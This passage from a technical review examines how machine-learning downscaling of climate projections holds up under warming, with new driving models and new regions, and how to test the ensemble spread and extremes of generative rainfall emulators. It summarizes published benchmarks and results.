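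The researchers trained each design seven times from different random starting weights. The predicted change in TXx varied more among the seven versions than the predicted change in average temperature did. The researchers suspect that a purely convolutional network is limited to functions too simple to extrapolate, but they did not test this explanation.

This comparison is weaker evidence than a pseudo-reality test because the global model's change is not the true local change. For the coldest night of the year, both networks concentrated the warming over the Pyrenees, while the global model spread it across the north-east. The networks' pattern could be realistic local detail or a failure to extrapolate, and the comparison can't show which.

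Ivanov, Fuentes Franco and Koenigk (2026), in *Can ML-based statistical downscaling models reliably extrapolate into the future?*, compared how a U-Net trained on reanalysis data and the regional model HCLIM downscaled EC-Earth3-Veg over Europe. Under low emissions, the U-Net performed about as well as HCLIM up to 2100. Under high emissions, it began to diverge modestly from HCLIM once the region had warmed by about 2 °C beyond the training climate, typically in 2060–2080. The divergence was greatest in summer, while winter trends stayed close to HCLIM's.

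Models trained on the past cannot be assumed to be reliable up to 2 °C of warming. The European study mainly concerns overall temperature trends, and CORDEX-ML-Bench found clear shortfalls on the hottest days at roughly that amount of warming. The limit depends on the statistic, and probably on the season and the network as well.

### Adding future years to the training

Training on simulated future years is the remedy with the best evidence. It corrected most of the TXx shortfall in three regions and across many network designs. Ivanov and colleagues found that adding some future regional data to the training set also restored their U-Net's long-term warming and seasonal pattern under high emissions.

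The network copies the regional model's errors, so the method assumes that that model responds correctly to warming. The training years must also cover the climate in which people will use the network, as they easily did in the mid-century test.

*Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* proposes training networks on global and regional simulations before transferring them to observations, so that their training covers a wider range of climates. The paper does not test this idea.

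### Removing the trend and predicting differences

Another approach keeps the warming signal out of the network's input. In *Mitigating Non-stationarity in Machine Learning-Based Downscaling of Climate Projections*, Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026) downscaled global maps from a German climate model under several emissions scenarios. A U-Net trained directly on historical data had an error of 0.43 °C in the yearly course of global-mean temperature under the mildest warming and 1.32 °C under the strongest. This is a striking failure because a coarse temperature map should already contain nearly all the information needed for the global mean.

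Their remedy has two parts. They remove a straight-line trend at each grid point and rescale what is left:

x′(t) = (x(t) − a − b·t) / σ

Here a + b·t is the fitted trend and σ is the standard deviation. The network also predicts only the difference from the interpolated coarse map, as R2-D2 does.

If the coarse cell warms by 3 °C but a network that predicts temperature directly stops responding halfway, its fine map warms by only 1.5 °C. If the network instead predicts the difference between the fine and coarse temperatures, which is then added to the coarse temperature, the fine map warms by the full 3 °C as long as that difference stays constant. With both changes, the error stayed below 0.27 °C in every scenario.

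This approach assumes that the coarse model's warming is right and that local differences from it stay about the same. If a slope loses its snow and warms by 4 °C while the cell around it warms by 3 °C, the network has to add the extra degree from patterns it learned while the snow was still there. A straight line also fits steady warming better than warming that stops or reverses, as it could under solar radiation modification, proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Wang, Visioni and colleagues also tested such scenarios, and some commonly used downscaling methods did worse on them than on ordinary emission paths.

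Predicting a difference requires the coarse version of the target variable as an input. CORDEX-ML-Bench supplies only fields from higher in the atmosphere, so one version of EnScale uses a related method, in which a linear model makes a first estimate and the network adds what the linear model leaves out. When trained only on past data, this version also removes the trend from the network's inputs, so that only the linear model represents the warming. This assumes that the linear relationship holds in a hotter climate and that the remainder doesn't change.

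These methods are all less well suited to heavy rain. The wettest day can become wetter even where average rainfall declines, so a straight-line trend in the average doesn't describe how the wettest day changes.

### Making past and future look alike

Domain adaptation uses coarse maps of the future during training, but not the fine maps that go with them. This is realistic, because global projections already exist. Wang, Yadav and Ganguly (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift*, applied it to daily temperature over the United States. Their network first turns each coarse map into a set of internal features. A small second network, the classifier, tries to tell from these features whether the map comes from the past or the future, and the main network learns to make that impossible:

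loss = error on past fine maps + α × alignment loss

The weight α was only 0.0005. Training pushes the features towards patterns that both periods share, in the hope that these patterns will still predict local detail in the future. The network adds its output to the interpolated coarse temperature, so removing signs of the future from the features doesn't remove the warming from the final map.

The researchers trained on 1951–2005 and tested on a high-emission future, with a regional simulation as the truth. These are the mean squared errors for one of their three pairs of global and regional models:

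| Period | Standard network (°C²) | With domain adaptation (°C²) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2040 | 4.55 | 4.15 | 9% |
| 2041–2070 | 4.64 | 4.17 | 10% |
| 2071–2099 | 5.01 | 4.39 | 12% |

From the first period to the last, the standard network's error grew by 0.46 and the adapted network's by 0.24, so adaptation roughly halved the growth. But about two thirds of the adapted network's advantage at the end of the century was already present in 2006–2040, when the climate had changed least, so much of the benefit may have little to do with extrapolation. The adapted network still underestimated temperatures on the hottest days across much of the country, although less so than the standard one.

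In the same experiment, carrying the global model's warming over unchanged may have increased the error late in the century. The error of quantile delta mapping, which adds the global model's change at each percentile to the corrected past value, rose from 6.12 in 2006–2040 to 8.12 in 2071–2099. The error of BCSD, which doesn't try to preserve that change, rose only from 5.88 to 6.30. One likely reason is that the regional model warmed by a different amount from the global model driving it.

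Domain adaptation assumes that past and future climates overlap enough to share useful patterns. It has little to correct if the two barely differ, and aligning them can make the results worse if they differ too much or if the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. Liu (2025) reports in *CERA* that a related way of aligning climates improved a learned formula for moist processes inside a climate model, and sees potential for downscaling.

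Wang, Yadav and Ganguly considered including rainfall but left it out because its distribution changed little between the past and the future in their simulations. This gave the classifier little difference to learn from, and they could not have told a real improvement from ordinary variation between training runs.

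## Applying a model to inputs and regions it has not seen

A downscaling model can also fail in today's climate if its inputs or its region change. Suppose an emulator has learned to copy a regional simulation of the Alps driven by global model A. Three changes could make it less accurate, and each needs its own test:

| Change | What the emulator has to do |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Work from A's own fields instead of averages of the regional simulation |
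| New global model | Work from the fields of global model B |
| New region | Downscale over Spain instead of the Alps |

The published CORDEX-ML-Bench scores include none of these changes, because they use perfect predictors and one driving model per region. The dataset also contains raw fields and a second global model for each region, but Rampal and colleagues left those results to a later study. They expect raw fields to reduce accuracy further, so the benchmark's errors are probably smaller than those in operational use. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* tests its emulators on a new emissions scenario, but also only with perfect predictors.

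### A different global model

CORDEX simulations form a matrix with a row for each global model and a column for each regional one. Many cells are empty because the simulations take so much computing. If an emulator trained on one cell also worked with other global models, it could fill the rest of its column with very little extra computing.

Baño-Medina and colleagues tested this idea for daily temperature around the Alps, using three simulations by the regional model ALADIN, driven by the global models NorESM, CNRM-CM5 and MPI. They trained separate emulators on each simulation, with both past and future years, so that the test wouldn't depend on extrapolation to a warmer climate. They then gave each emulator the fields of a global model it had not trained on and compared its output with ALADIN's own simulation for that model. They did this for all six combinations of training and test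 models, with both perfect and imperfect training.

Neither kind of training worked reliably. In most combinations, the two produced similar patterns of error, though the errors were smaller with perfect training. When the researchers swapped the training model and the test model, the errors changed sign.

An invented example shows why. These are average temperatures in °C:

| | Driven by A | Driven by B |
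|---|---|---|
| Global model, 1.5 km up | 6 | 5 |
| Regional model, 1.5 km up | 7 | 4 |
| Regional model, near the ground | 15 | 12 |

With perfect training on A, the emulator learns to add 8 °C to the temperature aloft. Given B's raw field, it returns 5 + 8 = 13 °C, which is 1 °C too warm. With imperfect training, it learns to add 9 °C and returns 14 °C, which is 2 °C too warm. If the modeller trains on B and tests on A, the two results are 1 °C and 2 °C too cold.

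Bias adjustment makes this worse. The correct adjustment for A is +1 °C, but applying it to B gives 14 °C. Adjusting B's field to match the 7 °C of the training data gives 15 °C, which reproduces A's climate. B needs an adjustment of −1 °C, and a modeller can find that only by running the regional model with B. Once that simulation exists, it is better to train a new emulator on it. Baño-Medina and colleagues conclude that this limits the use of emulators for filling the matrix. Emulators are better suited to new periods and scenarios from a global model that has already driven the regional one.

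The study covers one variable, one network design and one regional model, so it doesn't prove that every emulator will fail with a new global model. There are several possible remedies:

- **Train on several global models.** Rampal and colleagues call this promising in their task-force paper. The emulator can then learn how the regional model responds to different biases, but Baño-Medina and colleagues expect it to become less accurate for any single global model.
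- **Train on a regional simulation driven by a reanalysis.** This removes the global model's biases from the training data, but limits training to the recent climate.
- **Give the global and regional models the same forcing.** Part of the mismatch comes from differences such as how each model represents aerosols. Baño-Medina and colleagues cite work in which the mismatch nearly disappeared when both models used consistent forcing.
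- **Put a coarse regional model in between, as R2-D2 does.** The emulator then always receives fields from the same regional model.

The last option has the clearest logic, but each new global model then needs a physics simulation, even if only a coarse one.

### Correcting every driver towards the observed climate

Bias adjustment is more useful when the target is the real climate than when it is a regional model's output. All global models simulate the same real past, so an analyst can correct each one towards the same observations. An emulator has no such common reference, because the regional model it imitates produces a different climate for each global model that drives it.

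Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Neural Downscaling of Earth System Model Wind Fields*, trained a network on global winds near the ground for 1960–1999 from ERA5, an observation-based reanalysis. They averaged the 0.25° maps to several coarser grids and trained the network to restore the detail from each. The network is a neural operator, which treats a map as a continuous field sampled at certain points, so it can accept grids of different spacing. They then applied the network, without retraining, to bias-corrected winds from three global models.

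For the model GFDL-ESM4, the error in 95th-percentile wind speed in 2005–2014 was 1.21 m/s before correction, 0.45 m/s with the standard method BCSD and 0.31 m/s with the network. BCSD used the same bias correction and achieved 84% of the network's improvement, so the correction probably accounts for most of the success with new drivers.

In projections for 2070–2099, the network's wind trends closely followed the global model's. The network therefore preserved the large-scale trend, but this doesn't show that the trend or its local detail is correct. Because the network was trained on the whole globe, the experiment tests it on new inputs but not on new regions.

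### Moving to a different region

A regional physics model solves the same equations over the Andes as over the Alps. To apply it to a new region, a modeller supplies that region's terrain, land cover and boundary conditions. CCAM, for example, simulated both New Zealand and Southern Africa for CORDEX-ML-Bench. The model doesn't need local weather data to run, but it still needs checking, because its approximate formulas for small-scale processes may suit some climates better than others.

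A network may have learned facts about its training region that are false elsewhere. Some designs, such as DeepESD, can't be applied to a new region at all because they have outputs only for the points of their training grid. A network without an elevation map as input has no information about the mountains in a new region. In their task-force paper, Rampal and colleagues say that emulators and observation-trained models tend to perform well only in the region they were trained on.

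Saccardi, Pierzyna and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models*, measured the loss for three designs. They trained each on Central Europe to refine ERA5 from 25 km to the 5.5 km grid of a European reanalysis, then tested it in two other regions. These are the mean absolute errors for temperature:

| Model | Central Europe | Iberia and Morocco | Northern Scandinavia |
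|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff | 0.60 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.48 °C |
| CorrDiff's first step alone | 0.62 °C | 1.46 °C | 1.47 °C |
| Ensemble of U-Nets trained on CRPS | 0.62 °C | 1.36 °C | 1.30 °C |

CorrDiff's temperature error was about two and a half times as large in the two new regions as in Central Europe, and its wind errors were roughly 50% larger. It was the most accurate model in Central Europe but the least accurate in the new regions, so testing only in Central Europe would have favoured the wrong model for use elsewhere. Adding a penalty for missing fine-scale variability improved most scores slightly but raised the U-Net ensemble's temperature error in Scandinavia from 1.30 to 1.41 °C.

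The researchers did not train any models in the two test regions, so part of the increase may come from terrain and weather that are harder for any network to downscale, rather than from applying a model to a new region.

### RainShift and the map with no rain

*RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison with locally trained networks. In its benchmark, networks refine hourly ERA5 rainfall from 0.25° to the 0.1° grid of the satellite dataset IMERG. The 12 training regions are mostly in the Global North, where observations are plentiful, and the six test regions are mostly in the Global South. Each region is 20° wide. The networks were trained on data from 2001–2020 and tested on data from 2021–2022.

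The table gives the diffusion model's CRPS in mm per hour. The last column gives the CRPS of a map that never has any rain, which equals the region's mean rainfall because the map's error in each cell is the true rainfall there.

| Test region | Interpolated ERA5 | Trained on western North America | Trained on all 12 regions | Trained locally | No rain at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.10 |
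| Amazon Basin | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.18 |
| West Africa | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Horn of Africa | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| Tibetan Plateau | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Melanesia | 0.434 | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.275 | 0.31 |

When trained only on western North America, the diffusion model had up to 30% higher error than when trained locally. With all 12 training regions, the gap was 17% on the Tibetan Plateau and below 4% elsewhere. Across all the networks, Harder and colleagues report performance losses of up to 37%, excluding two cases in which a deterministic network failed. Adding training regions helped in most places, but not in the Horn of Africa.

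These losses look small partly because the local networks had little skill on this score to begin with. In the Amazon, the locally trained network scored 0.171, while a map that always shows no rain would score about 0.18. In the Horn of Africa and Tibet, the dry map does about as well as the network, within rounding. Interpolated ERA5 does much worse than the dry map everywhere, and Harder and colleagues note that ERA5 tends to produce too much weak rain. The networks typically beat interpolated ERA5 by 30% to 50%, but this is therefore weak evidence that their rainfall maps are useful.

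As a remedy, Harder and colleagues used quantile mapping to give the inputs in a new region the same distribution as those in the training region. In West Africa, this cut the error of the deterministic network trained on western North America from 0.308 to 0.079 mm per hour. In Tibet, it cut the error from 18,114 to 0.025. Quantile mapping stopped the breakdowns, but both of the reduced errors are close to that of a map with no precipitation, so they are weak evidence of skill. At Cape Horn, it raised the adversarial network's error from 0.075 to 0.093.

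### An easier move within one climate

A network can work much better when it is applied only a short distance from where it was trained. Blunn, Bull Green and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Transferability of Machine Learning Downscaling Under Varying Surface and Orographic Conditions*, trained a U-Net to refine temperature around Paris from 2.2 km to 300 m. They divided the area into 25 square patches, each 24 km wide, kept five for testing, and trained on between one and 20 of the others. They made ten random selections for each number of training patches and kept the total amount of training data the same.

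Accuracy on unseen patches levelled off after about five training patches, with an average error 5.6% lower than the 2.2 km model's. The network needed detailed maps of elevation, buildings and water, and of how these differed from their coarse versions. It performed well on slopes steeper than those in its training data. But when trained only on low-lying patches, it predicted temperatures that were too high over higher ground.

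The result is encouraging for a weather service that can run only a few small high-resolution simulations. But it covers less than a month of one summer, and the researchers chose to study a single climate, so it doesn't show that five patches around Paris would be enough for Marseille.

### When the global driver is also a learned model

Some systems also replace the global physics model with a network. HiRO-ACEv2, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), imitates X-SHiELD, a physics model that simulates the whole atmosphere on a 3 km grid. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*. ACE is a network that simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps on a 100 km grid. HiRO is a diffusion model that refines ACE's rainfall, wind and sea-level pressure to 3 km, dividing each coarse cell into 1,024 fine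 ones.

ACE and HiRO were trained on the same X-SHiELD simulation, for 2014–2022. ACE's output therefore resembles the averaged X-SHiELD fields used to train HiRO, and the researchers needed no bias correction. This avoids the mismatch between global and regional models, but it limits HiRO to one driver, the version of ACE tuned to X-SHiELD.

Producing a year of global 3 km data with ACE and HiRO takes about 0.3% of the energy that X-SHiELD needs, and almost all of that goes into downscaling. ACE simulates the year in under five minutes, and HiRO then takes 2.75 days to downscale it on one high-end graphics processor. A year of data for a single area, 16° on each side, takes 12 minutes. These figures don't include training or the 11-year X-SHiELD run that supplied the training data.

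Kwa and colleagues tested the parts separately before testing the chain:

1. **HiRO alone.** They gave it averaged X-SHiELD fields for 2023, a year kept out of training. For every variable, the 99.9999th percentile was within 3% of X-SHiELD's. In the first version, *HiRO-ACE* (2025), that percentile of rainfall reached only 78% of the target.
2. **ACE alone.** It ran freely for ten years and produced 69 tropical cyclones a year, compared with 75 in X-SHiELD. It made too few weak storms and slightly too many strong ones.
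3. **Both together.** The distributions of rain, wind and pressure still matched X-SHiELD's closely far into the extremes. The most energetic cyclones were too common, because ACE had produced too many strong storms.

Testing the parts separately also shows where an error begins. In Senj, a Croatian town known for violent downslope winds, winds from the strongest directions had a bias of about −15%. The bias was almost the same whether the input was X-SHiELD's own coarse fields or ACE's, so it came from HiRO.

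The Senj example also shows that matching the global 99.9999th percentile, the headline figure for extremes, doesn't guarantee the right extremes in one town. A year of data between 65°S and 65°N contains about 70 billion values per variable, so even the top millionth contains 70,000 values.

HiRO-ACEv2 can't yet simulate a warmer climate. Ai2 announced in October 2026 (*HiRO-ACEv2*) that it plans to train on an X-SHiELD simulation of a world 4 °C warmer.

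### Learned atmosphere models over a warmer ocean

A learned atmosphere model that supplies the input for downscaled climate projections must respond correctly to warming. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), an international comparison, tested this response in eight learned models trained on ERA5 data from 1979–2014. The models received observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, but not CO₂ concentration. In today's climate, they typically had smaller biases than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4.

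The researchers then raised the temperature of the whole ocean surface by 2 °C and by 4 °C. In physics models, the air warms by about as much as the ocean, and by more over land. Seven of the learned models responded as follows (the eighth is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD):

| Models | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Fairly close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
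| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Widespread warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

Cooler land is physically implausible here. A downscaling network would turn it into a detailed local map of cooling, and a reader could not tell from the map that it was wrong.

In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) calls the models' responses "very diverse and mostly unreliable". He suggests that they learn correlations rather than physics. In weather data, tomorrow usually resembles today, so a network can learn to keep the air near its present temperature even when the ocean below is suddenly much warmer. He reports early results suggesting that training on simulations with varied, almost random ocean temperatures could help.

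A uniform jump of 4 °C is a harsh test for a network trained only on recent weather, but some of the models also failed to reproduce past warming. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that land warmed by 0.96 °C over 1981–2014 in ERA5. Most physics simulations gave 0.63 to 1.06 °C of warming, while the learned models ranged from 0.28 °C of cooling to 1.18 °C of warming.

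A model that reproduces the past trend can also fail when its inputs change. An earlier model, ACE2-ERA5, received CO₂ as an input and reproduced the warming. When Baxter and colleagues held CO₂ constant but let the ocean warm as observed, the model's warming over land disappeared. In a similar experiment, physics models still produced about two thirds of their land warming. ACE2-ERA5 had apparently used rising CO₂ as a shortcut to the trend. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that ACE2.1-ERA5, a version without CO₂ as an input, did not properly learn the trend from ocean temperatures.

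These failures may not apply to the ACE model inside HiRO-ACEv2, because it was first trained on 90 years of physics simulations, including some designed to separate the effects of CO₂ and ocean temperature. But it still has to be tested separately in a warmer climate.

### Tests to run before using a new driver or region

The tests should change one thing at a time, so that a modeller can tell which change caused an error:

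1. **Start with perfect predictors.** Score the network on years kept out of training, in its own region. This gives the error of the downscaling step alone.
2. **Switch to raw inputs.** Use the same years and the same global model, and try the inputs both with and without bias adjustment. The increase in error is the cost of raw inputs.
3. **Switch the global model.** Keep at least one regional simulation with a different driver out of training, and compare the network with it. Check the average, the extremes and the change between past and future. If no such simulation exists, run a short one for each period before producing a large ensemble.
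4. **Compare the new region with the old one.** Blunn and colleagues measure the overlap between the two with:

   overlap = 1 − ½ Σ_b |p_train(b) − p_new(b)|

Here p(b) is the share of values in bin b, for example between 100 and 150 m of elevation. The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. Comparing only the widths of the two ranges can mislead. Training data from 0 to 150 m span a wider range than a new region from 200 to 300 m, but the overlap is zero. The weather inputs need the same check as the terrain.
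5. **The test data need to be whole regions held out of training.** Random grid cells are too close to their neighbours to test a move to a new region. The network's results need comparing with interpolation, with a locally trained network where data allow and, for rainfall, with a map that has no rain.
6. **A learned driver needs testing before it is connected.** The test is to warm its ocean by 2 °C and 4 °C and compare the response over land and sea with that of several physics models. If CO₂ is also an input, it needs to be changed separately. The last step is to run the whole chain and compare its errors with those of the downscaling step alone.

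If the network fails the third test, users can retrain it with simulations from more global models or run a coarse regional model first and feed its output to the network. If it fails the fifth, even a few small simulations from the new region may help, provided they cover the region's full range of elevation and weather.

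## Checking extremes and the spread of the ensemble

A generative model can produce 150 mm storms at the right frequency over a century and still give an inaccurate range of outcomes for any particular day, so the two need separate tests. An engineer estimating the size of a 50-year flood needs the right frequency, while someone asking how bad one simulated storm could have been needs the right range for that day.

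A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other because the variance of local rainfall has two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | X)] + Var(E[y | X])

Here X is the coarse state and y is the local rainfall. The first part is the variation among days with the same coarse state, and the second is the variation between coarse states. Suppose the true variance at a site is 100 mm², with 60 from the first part and 40 from the second. A model that generates nearly the same map every time for a given day, but exaggerates the differences between days, might have 5 from the first and 95 from the second. Its total variance is right, but its ensemble for each day is far too narrow.

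### Measuring the spread

A rank histogram shows where the true value falls within the ensemble. For each day and grid cell, the analyst counts how many of the n members are below the true value. If the true value comes from the same distribution as the members, every count from 0 to n is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the true value lies outside the ensemble too often, so the ensemble is too narrow, while a dome means the ensemble is too wide.

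Analysts also compare the spread with the error of the ensemble average:

spread² = (n + 1)/(n − 1) × average of (Xᵢ − X̄)²

The factor in front corrects for the small number of members. Over many days, the spread should equal the root-mean-square error of the ensemble average. CRPS combines accuracy and spread in one number, and lower is better.

In this invented example, four days have the same coarse state, but their true rainfall is 5, 15, 25 and 35 mm. Each ensemble has three members that average 20 mm, so the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean is 11.2 mm in every case.

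| Ensemble for every day (mm) | Members below the truth on the four days | Spread ÷ error | CRPS (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.03 | 7.2 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0.21 | 9.1 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2.07 | 7.8 |
| 20 (a single map) | – | 0 | 10.0 |

A rank histogram can be flat even when the ensemble is poor. Maps drawn at random from a long archive, ignoring the day's weather, would give a flat histogram because the truth is like another draw from the archive. CRPS would detect this, since an ensemble that used the day's weather would score better. Errors in the extremes also barely affect a rank histogram, because it pools all days and most are ordinary. If one value in a thousand is extreme, getting the rank of every extreme wrong changes each bar by at most 0.1 percentage points.

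### The UK diffusion emulator

*Machine learning emulation of precipitation from km-scale UK regional climate simulations* (Addison, Kendon and colleagues, 2024) uses enough data to test both frequency and spread. Its diffusion model, CPMGEM, imitates a 2.2 km Met Office model over England and Wales. It turns 60 km maps of pressure, humidity, temperature and vorticity (the spin of the air) into daily rainfall at 8.8 km. The data come from 12 Met Office simulations under high emissions, each covering three 20-year periods between 1981 and 2080. Of these 720 years, the researchers used 504 for training and 108 for testing.

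With perfect predictors, the emulator matched the frequency of daily rainfall up to more than 200 mm. The researchers also compared return levels, the rainfall amounts exceeded on average once in a given number of years, for London and Lancaster. For return periods of 1 and about 10 years, the emulator's errors were mostly between −10% and +5%. For 108 years, they ranged from about −27% to +23%, with a few outliers for London. But the 108-year level is the highest value in the test data, so chance could explain much of that range.

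BCSD, the standard statistical method, matched these return levels about as well as a typical run of the emulator, although it had the advantage of receiving the coarse rainfall as input. It did much worse on spatial structure. At a scale of about 63 km, its variability was 47% too low, compared with 4% for the emulator. Good return levels at single sites are therefore weak evidence that a method will give a flood model realistic storms.

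The emulator made six maps for each day. Their rank histogram was roughly flat, and the overall ratio of spread to error was 0.99, close to the ideal value of 1. The ratio was 0.76 where the spread was below 5 mm a day and 1.14 where it was above, so the spread was too small in the more predictable cases and somewhat too large in the others. These two errors nearly cancelled in the overall ratio.

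The emulator, using global-model inputs adjusted to the regional model's mean and variability, gave a 17% increase in winter rainfall between the first and last periods, compared with 23% in the regional model. Summer rainfall decreased by 39% in the emulator and 40% in the regional model. The test years came from the same three periods as the training years, so these results don't test extrapolation to a warmer climate.

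### Eight days over France

*Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* tests the UK design and three other models on a 12 km regional model over France. Two are U-Nets, one with an asymmetric loss and one with a Bernoulli-Gamma output, which gives a probability distribution for rainfall in each cell. In the third, ParamDiffusion, the Bernoulli-Gamma network first produces maps of its three parameters. A diffusion model then turns these into a coherent rainfall map, without receiving the coarse weather data directly.

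The researchers trained all four models on data for 1951–2100 with high future emissions, and tested them on 2005–2100 in a simulation with moderate emissions. Both diffusion models reproduced the climate statistics well, including the 99th percentile in single cells and in 3-by-3 blocks. For average rainfall over the whole area, their highest percentiles were at most about 1 mm too low.

The researchers then chose eight days and used each generative model to produce 1,000 maps per day. They averaged rainfall over 3 by 3 cells, so that a storm misplaced by one cell would matter less, and checked whether the true value lay between the lowest and highest generated values.

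| Day | Heaviest rain in any cell | How the two diffusion models did |
|---|---|---|
| Most rain in total (2071) | 172 mm | Some peaks above their range |
| Wettest single cell (2098) | 269 mm | Peak more than 50 mm above their range |
| Largest contrasts (2052) | 243 mm | Some peaks above the range; ParamDiffusion too wet in the south-east |
| Rain everywhere (2009) | 48 mm | Almost all within the range |
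| Drizzle (2008) | 7 mm | Almost all within the range, but the maps varied too much |
| Arbitrary day (2022) | 30 mm | Almost all within the range |
| Arbitrary day (2045) | 56 mm | UK design missed one area of rain; ParamDiffusion included it |
| Arbitrary day (2099) | 142 mm | Some peaks above their range |

On the day with the wettest cell, the UK design fell short by at most 55 mm and ParamDiffusion by at most 51 mm, while the asymmetric-loss U-Net had an error of 149 mm. Some generated maps showed a suitably intense storm in the wrong place. Neither diffusion model was consistently better across the eight days. The researchers conclude that diffusion models are good at climate statistics but can't yet replace a regional model for the most severe local storms.

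That conclusion is reasonable for anyone who needs the worst case to appear among the maps, but it is less clear that the models' probabilities are wrong. Even with a perfect ensemble of 1,000 maps, the true value would lie above every map once in 1,001 cases. The test period has about 144 million daily values, so about 143,000 of them should lie above the ensemble's range, most likely on the kind of days chosen for their heavy rain. Addison and colleagues similarly note of their own examples that the most extreme day in a simulation is usually one on which the unpredictable part of the rain happened to be large. A fairer test would choose days by their coarse fields alone, or count the values above the range over all days and compare the total with the expected number.

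One result suggests that the diffusion step loses part of the tail. In single cells, the Bernoulli-Gamma network covered the true values best, and the distribution parameters it predicts are the only weather information that ParamDiffusion receives. Either ParamDiffusion too rarely produces the high amounts that those parameters allow, or the Bernoulli-Gamma range is too wide.

### Weak rivals and the value of diffusion

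The French team cites the UK study as an example of how comparisons with squared-error U-Nets overstate the benefit of diffusion, although Addison and colleagues also compared their emulator with BCSD. Over France, the stronger U-Net did narrow the gap:

| Model | Daily error (RMSE, mm) | Time to produce 96 years |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net with asymmetric loss | 3.50 | under 10 seconds |
| Bernoulli-Gamma U-Net | 3.48 | under 1 minute |
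| ParamDiffusion | 3.29 | 16 hours |
| UK design | 3.18 | 48 hours |

For the generative models, these errors are calculated from the average of 50 simulations. The diffusion models' averages are only 6% to 9% more accurate than the asymmetric-loss U-Net's predictions, and part of that difference arises because the U-Net wasn't trained to minimize squared error. The U-Net also reproduced the 99th percentile reasonably well.

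The argument is right about single sites, but there is still a case for diffusion. The asymmetric-loss U-Net still had too little detail at scales below about 300 km and too much rain over the whole area on the wettest days, and it can't produce a range of outcomes. Addison and colleagues explain that they kept squared error because nobody had yet found a loss that gives a U-Net realistic small-scale structure. A modeller who needs only local return levels has good reason to try the asymmetric-loss U-Net first, since it needs less computing.

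### Good spread and good projections in New Zealand

In *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*, Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues (2026) compared a U-Net with two adversarial networks, two diffusion models and three flow-matching models. They trained each on 1960–2096 output from the regional model CCAM driven by one global model, then tested it on CCAM simulations driven by four others. They used perfect predictors for both training and testing.

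These are the results for five of the models. The first column shows how far the rank histogram of a ten-member ensemble is from flat, with 0 being flat. The other columns are about rainfall on the wettest day of the year (Rx1day).

| Model | Unevenness of rank histogram | Rx1day error, 2070–2099 (mm) | Bias in the change in Rx1day (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResGAN-v1, adversarial | 0.133 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
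| ResGAN-v2, adversarial | 0.038 | 9.3 | −6.9 |
| ResDDPM, two-step diffusion | Slightly too narrow | 6.5 | −5.3 |
| RCMFlow, flow matching | 0.016 or less | 21.5 | −6.8 |
| RCM-tFlow, flow matching | 0.016 or less | 6.4 | −1.7 |

ResGAN-v1 had the worst spread. Its maps for the same day were so similar that the model was nearly deterministic, yet it had no average bias in the future change. RCMFlow had one of the flattest histograms, but it produced far too many very heavy falls, so its Rx1day error was almost as large as the U-Net's 25.5 mm. Good spread on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence that a model gets extremes right, and it doesn't show whether the projected change is right.

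All the models except ResGAN-v1 and RCM-tFlow underestimated the increase in Rx1day, even though their training data ran almost to the end of the century. The researchers can't confidently explain the two successes. ResGAN-v1's loss penalizes errors in the heaviest rain, but so does the loss of ResGAN-v2, which underestimated the increase. RCM-tFlow starts from noise with more extreme values than a bell curve, but a two-step model with the same kind of noise had a bias of −6.8 points. The researchers accept that chance may have played a part, so a new user should test the change signal of the exact model rather than rely on its type.

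The method used to step from noise to a map, and the number of steps, also affect the ensemble's spread. One flow-matching model needed more than 100 steps to reach a well-calibrated spread with the simplest method. A method that also reuses the velocity from the previous step needed only 25, with no extra evaluations of the network. A spread test is therefore valid only if it uses the same settings as the final product.

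### What 15,000 years of local weather reveal

Emulators that need little computing power let researchers estimate how much of a projected local change is due to chance. *Downscaling with AI reveals the large role of internal variability* (Rampal, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) used the ResGAN-v1 design to downscale more than 15,000 simulated years over New Zealand, covering 20 global models and four emission scenarios. The data included large sets of runs from two global models, 40 from one and 20 from the other. Runs within each set differed only in their starting conditions, so their average change estimates the response to greenhouse gases, and the differences between them show internal variability, the part due to chaotic weather.

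The researchers compared 2080–2099 with 1986–2005 and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation between runs. For the wettest day of a decade, the ratio was 0.77 after downscaling and 1.12 in the global model. For the hottest day of a decade, it was about 3.3 after downscaling and 3.2 in the global model.

These ratios determine how many runs a planner needs. The average of N runs has a relative error of:

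1 / (SNR · √N)

To bring this down to 20%, a planner needs about 42 runs for local rainfall, 20 for rainfall on the global model's grid, and three for local temperature. A single run can be badly misleading. In Christchurch, changes in the wettest day of a decade ranged from −30% to +150% between runs.

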